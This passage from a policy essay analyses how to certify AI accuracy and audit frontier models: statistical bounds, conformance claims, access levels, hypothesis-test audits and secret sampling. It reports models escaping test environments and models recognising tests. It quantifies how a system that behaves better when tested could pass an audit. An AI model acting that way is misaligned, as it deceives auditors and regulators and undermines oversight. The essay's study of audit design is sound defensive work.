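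By the 3/n bound, however, 1,000 copies without a failure support only a rate below 0.3%. Any lower estimate depends on the assumed distribution, and 1,000 values can't confirm its shape so far from the average. If one alteration in 10,000 made the model fail for some unrelated reason, a sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of missing it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold. They report that RoMA's estimates for the small ACAS Xu networks came within 1% of exact calculations, but this is weak evidence about much larger networks or extremely rare failures.

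An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 inputs, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million inputs. More importantly, gRoMA examines only inputs that the model already classifies correctly, so a model that mislabels 40% of unaltered photographs could get an excellent score. The division of labour between authority and tester is sensible, but the tester should measure accuracy by counting errors on a random sample.

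### One conformance claim with numbers

deVadoss gives the most complete definition of what a provider should have to claim. The claim is about a fixed configuration of the system, including its model version and settings. It states that the failure rate is below a limit, under declared conditions and with a declared confidence, until it expires. It also names a fallback for when the claim no longer holds. Here is a claim for the credit agency, with invented figures.

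| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 3.2, accepting at 60 points or more |
| Failure | The score is over 10 points away from an independent expert's score based on the full file |
| Declared conditions | 70% salaried applicants, 20% self-employed, 10% recently arrived in the country |
| Limit and confidence | Below 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Test | 400 random applications, with at most 12 failures |
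| Expiry | After 10,000 applications, any change of configuration, or an alarm from monitoring |
| Fallback | An employee assesses the application |

A test with nine failures passes, with an observed failure rate of 2.25% and an upper bound of about 3.9%. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would have a 3.6% chance of passing.

The result depends on the declared conditions, so the agency can turn an almost certain failure into a likely pass without changing the model. Suppose the model fails for 1% of salaried applicants, 4% of the self-employed and 10% of recent arrivals. Under the declared mix of 70%, 20% and 10%, its failure rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.5%, and it has about an 80% chance of passing. If the real shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, the failure rate is 5.5%, and the model would pass a test using those shares only about 1% of the time.

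deVadoss limits the damage with a formula. The hidden difference can't exceed the share of applicants who would have to change groups to turn one mix into the other, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. Here that is 0.4 × 9, or 3.6 percentage points, and the actual difference is 3. A regulator can compare the declared mix with the mix in the logs and fine the agency for the gap. But deVadoss also proves that, under fairly general conditions, no finite fine makes complete honesty the most profitable choice. Halving a small lie halves the gain but cuts the fine to a quarter, so a small enough lie always pays. A larger fine only makes the most profitable lie smaller.

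Expiry protects against changes in the model and its users, but it means the agency must test repeatedly. If the agency keeps submitting a model with a true failure rate of 5%, the model has about an even chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A regulator could keep the total risk of a false pass below 5% by halving the permitted risk with each attempt. By the tenth attempt, however, a model could fail at most four of the 400 cases and still pass, and even a good model with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass only about 3% of the time. deVadoss therefore also considers a rule that limits the share of certified systems that are unacceptable, instead of the chance of ever certifying one.

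Auditors could draw the 400 cases from logged applications, using a secret list whose fingerprint they publish in advance. The system then can't behave differently during the test, and the auditor can't swap cases afterwards. An independent person still has to decide which scores were failures, because deVadoss concedes that a provider who controls this judgement can corrupt the whole audit. All the paper's evidence comes from simulations, and nobody has yet shown what such a scheme would cost a real lender.

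### Who should decide, and what numbers leave out

Levy and Perl would let a public authority set the error limit because the choice depends on values and affects who pays when the system causes harm. They are right that measurement can't settle it. If 200,000 people a year apply for credit, a limit of 5% permits up to 10,000 wrong scores. An authority that publishes the limit has to defend it, whereas a provider that chooses its own threshold under Article 9 can leave it in a technical file.

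A reasonable limit also depends on what would replace the system. Suppose the model fails in 3% of cases, while employees fail in 2% but cost €20 more per application. Replacing the model would then prevent ten failures per 1,000 applications and cost €20,000, or €2,000 per failure prevented. deVadoss points out that a regulator who counts only failures would favour replacing the model whatever the cost. Whether €2,000 is too much depends on what a wrong score does to the applicant.

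A limit can also weaken a provider's incentive to improve. An agency with a 4.9% error rate might see no reason to reduce errors further, although Article 9 requires it to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Authorities would have to treat the limit as a minimum requirement that doesn't replace this duty.

The strongest argument for the Act's documents and procedures is that some of their purposes are unrelated to failure rates. An applicant who wants to contest her score needs the log of her own case, however low the average error rate is. Documentation can also reveal that a system has the wrong purpose. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under aviation's main standard, DO-178. Their claim is compatible with the Boeing 737 Max crashes only if "failure" means departing from the requirements, because the flight software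 did what its designers had specified. Testing the software against those requirements could not have shown that the requirements were dangerous.

But these aims don't justify leaving accuracy undefined, and authorities can improve matters without a new law. Article 9 obliges providers to set probabilistic thresholds before testing, and Article 15 obliges them to declare accuracy. Once these duties apply, an authority could ask every provider which population its accuracy figure describes, which version of the system it covers, how many random cases support it and with what confidence, since a provider that can't answer hasn't shown that its figure is true.

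## Outside audits of the most capable general-purpose models

A credit agency can at least describe the applicants its accuracy figure covers. This is harder for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because people use the same model to draft letters, ask about symptoms and write software. Many also run it as an agent, which carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Governments now want outsiders to check the most capable of these models, known as frontier models. But most of the new rules require auditors to check whether a company follows its procedures, and few require them to check how its models behave.

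### What the auditors have to confirm

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls should also prevent models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

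The accord originally contained no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The commitments are voluntary. President Trump called them "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

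The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can do this when a provider's documents don't show whether the provider complies, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. However, the Act sets no maximum failure rate to compare the test results with.

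California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish plans for dealing with severe risks and update them every year, according to Akerman. An official can confirm that a plan exists. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that neither state requires an independent audit of whether the developer follows it. New York's legislature had passed such a requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

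Illinois adopted the requirement that New York dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state will require a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with its own published plan for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping the developer's control. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

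California has since passed one law that sets criteria for independent verification organisations and another that, from 2029, bars unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) notes that both laws define these audits as assessments of the "internal controls, processes or systems" needed to comply with state law. This definition, too, concerns the company more than the model.

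Auditing a company against its own plan favours companies that promise little. A developer that promises to "consider" its test results before a release will pass more easily than one that promises to cancel the release if the model fails 1% of the tests. Weak compliance should be less of a problem than it was with New York City's hiring audits, since there are only a few frontier developers and a missing report will be easy to notice.

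### Why behaviour is the hardest part

An auditor can quickly establish whether a company tested a model before release, but assessing the model's behaviour first requires knowing what counts as a failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) contrasts fairness, for which regulators have written rules such as the four-fifths rule, with safety, where many researchers assume they will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. The same description of how a toxin works might help a nursing student or a poisoner, so two competent judges could disagree about whether the model should have given it. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell described the same problem, a missing specification, in learned systems generally.

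Even with an agreed definition of failure, a failure rate can only be calculated for a particular mix of tasks. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of teachers who use a model for lesson plans and programmers who use it for software. An average over both groups does not describe either group's failure rate. Failure rates are harder to measure for agents because their tasks have many steps. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of an error, a task with 500 steps has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error. Some of those errors will be harmless, and the agent will correct others, so a judge has to follow the whole task to know whether it failed.

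Frontier models also change quickly. If a developer releases a new version every two months, a yearly audit that tests one version leaves five untested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Those methods also have faults, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

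The failures that worry governments most may be extremely rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and its model gives usable help with a biological weapon in one of every 10 million, or ten times a day. By the 3/n bound, to show that the rate is lower than one in 10 million, people with the right expertise would have to check 30 million conversations and find no such failure. Auditors therefore write dangerous requests themselves and count how often the model helps. This finds failures much faster, but it measures the failure rate among dangerous requests, and nobody knows exactly how many of those the model receives.

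### What different kinds of access reveal

An auditor with query access, also called black-box access, sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, as an ordinary user does. Some auditors also receive partial internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs. Others might receive the model's parameters, called weights, or be allowed to read company documents and question staff.

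| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the tested version fails on the auditor's requests | Why it fails, and whether customers get the same version |
| Queries and output probabilities | Also how close the model came to a different output | Whether it has abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out |
| Weights | Whether further training brings out a dangerous ability | Which filters and instructions surround the model in the product |
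| Documents, logs and staff | What the company tested, who approved the release and what they knew | How often the model fails |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends query access as the minimum for every audit. This access gives auditors evidence directly from the system without revealing the developer's trade secrets, and they can use the same test on models built in different ways. But outputs can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. An auditor who must confirm that internal controls work, as the accord requires, also needs documents and conversations with staff.

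Giving an auditor either query access or the model's weights puts confidential information at risk. An auditor who sends questions through the developer's interface reveals them to the developer, who could train the next version on them. An auditor who holds the weights can keep the questions secret, but the weights are the developer's most valuable asset and could be stolen. Outside evaluators have generally not received frontier weights, according to *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report on this dilemma summarised in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

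*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous verification that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. Labeling each audit with its level would at least stop a company from presenting a week of queries as a full audit.

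### An audit as a hypothesis test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also proposes a way to decide how much evidence an audit of behaviour needs. It treats the audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the results would be very unlikely if it were true. The null hypothesis is like a legal presumption, such as the presumption of innocence. Whoever wants to reject it has the burden of proof and must collect enough evidence to do so.

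Suppose the law allows a model to give dangerous help in at most 1% of cases from a defined set of harmful requests. An auditor draws 1,000 requests from the set at random, and experts judge the answers. A model exactly at the limit would fail about ten times, but it could fail six or fourteen times by chance. If the law accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption, the possible results are as follows.

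| Failures in 1,000 requests | If the law presumes that the model complies | If the law presumes that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The presumption stands | The developer has proved compliance |
| 5 to 15 | The presumption stands | The developer hasn't proved compliance |
| 16 or more | The regulator has proved a violation | The developer hasn't proved compliance |

A model with the same nine failures may stay on the market if it is presumed safe but not if it is presumed dangerous. The right presumption depends on whether it is worse to ban a safe model or to allow a dangerous one, which statistics can't determine.

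The presumption also determines who benefits when the auditor gets little access. Suppose the developer permits only 200 requests. If the law presumes compliance, the regulator needs six failures to show a violation. A model that fails 2% of the time, twice the limit, has only a 21% chance of producing that many, compared with an 85% chance of producing the 16 failures needed in 1,000 requests. The developer therefore gains by restricting access. If the law presumes non-compliance, 200 requests can't clear the model even if it never fails, because the developer needs at least 299 clean answers. The developer then has a reason to give the auditor more access.

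When developers bear the burden of proof, some models that meet the limit will still fail the test. If a model fails on 0.5% of requests, half the limit, its developer has only a 44% chance of proving compliance in a test of 1,000 requests. With 3,000 requests, the chance is about 92%. For abilities that could cause mass casualties, 2,000 extra requests seem a small burden.

All of this requires a specified failure rate, such as 1%. Auditors in Illinois will have only the numbers that developers choose to put in their plans, so if a plan contains none, the auditors will have no failure rate to test.

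### Sampling secretly from real use

A hypothesis test gives the wrong answer if the system behaves better when it is being tested. Vadlamani and colleagues warn about pre-release tests by citing the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent AI models often identify their situation as a possible test.

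deVadoss calculates how much this could matter. Let p be the failure rate in real use, d the probability that the system recognises a test case, and e the share of its failures that it avoids when it does. The auditor then observes a failure rate of

p × (1 − d × e)

Suppose the maximum acceptable failure rate is 5%, and a system passes an audit if it fails at most 11 of 400 test cases. A system that fails 6% of the time in real use would almost never pass if it behaved the same way in the audit. But if it recognises every case as a test and avoids 60% of the failures it would otherwise have, its expected failure rate in the audit falls to 2.4%, and it passes 74% of the time. If it recognises only half of the cases, it passes about 9% of the time. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured in this way how often a real product recognises test cases or what share of its failures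 it avoids when it does.

The proposed remedy is to take the test cases from real use, with a secret, fingerprinted list like the one described for the credit agency's conformance claim. The auditor chooses the list at random before the work arrives, and independent judges later decide which of the listed outputs were failures. The system in the example then passes only 0.2% of the time, however well it recognises tests.

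Secret sampling can't replace tests before release, when there is no real use to sample. It also misses most rare dangers. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns making a pathogen, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including even one. Auditors still need to write dangerous requests themselves, and the model may recognise those as tests. Secret sampling works best for common failures, such as an agent deleting files it should have kept or falsely reporting that a task is complete.

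### What the judges would have to do

Secret sampling depends heavily on the people who judge the outputs. Their work must go undetected while the system is still making decisions. For example, a judge who opens an agent's files halfway through a task might leave a trace the agent can detect. Judges also need permission to read what real users wrote, which will often include private or commercially secret material.

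Judges must also make fewer mistakes than the system they are judging. If a system fails in 0.1% of cases, judges who examine 10,000 outputs should find ten failures. But if they wrongly mark 1% of the good outputs as failures, they will report about 100 more, making the failure rate look eleven times as high as it is. If a second panel re-examined every output the first had marked as a failure, and made mistakes at the same rate but independently of the first, only about one false alarm would remain. deVadoss's simulations don't include errors by judges, so they understate the work a real audit would take.

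Judging the tasks also takes time. If a judge needs half an hour to follow an agent's task, 400 tasks take 200 hours. Putting an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate would require about 3,000 tasks without a failure, or 1,500 hours. Another AI model could do much of this work, but Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would then audit the auditor. Human experts could judge a random subset of the tasks again to estimate how often the AI judge is wrong, though this only helps if the AI judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the experts.

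Judges and auditors also need to be independent of the developer. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois requires independent, experienced auditors with access to all necessary materials. MINT Research records a stricter proposal, under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. A state could do this by assigning auditors at random from a public register like California's.

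Secret samples could also show whether an auditor is too lenient. Suppose an auditor states a failure rate of r. For each sampled case, a regulator calculates (r − 1)² if the system failed and r² if it didn't, then averages the results. The expected average is lowest when r is the true rate. If the true rate is 6%, the expected average is 0.0564 for an auditor who states 6% and 0.0580 for one who states 2%. The difference is small, so a regulator would need results from several audits to distinguish a lenient auditor from an unlucky one.
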